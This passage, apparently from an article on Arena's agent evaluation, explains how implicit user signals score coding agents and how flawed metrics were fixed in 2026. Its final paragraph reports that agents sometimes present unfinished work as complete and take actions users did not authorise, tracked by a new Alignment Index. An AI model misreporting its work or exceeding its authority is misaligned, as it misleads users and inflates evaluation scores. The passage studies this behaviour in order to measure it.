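- how quickly it recovered from errors on the command line
- whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist

This method collects evidence from people who would never press a voting button. In one week, Arena recorded about 160,000 agent tasks.

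Choosing signals that measure quality is difficult. The original score for fixing mistakes was based only on what happened after a user's correction. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed eight would score 80%, while a model that made two and fixed one would score 50%, despite making far fewer mistakes. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to count every turn it could judge. In October, it corrected a similar fault in the command-line score, which had given no credit to models that made no errors. It updated its signals again in November.

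Users' reactions also depend on what they notice. Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete. If the user believes the agent, they may mark the task as a success, which raises the model's score. In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index to track false claims of this kind and actions the user didn't authorise. The index is based on 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models.
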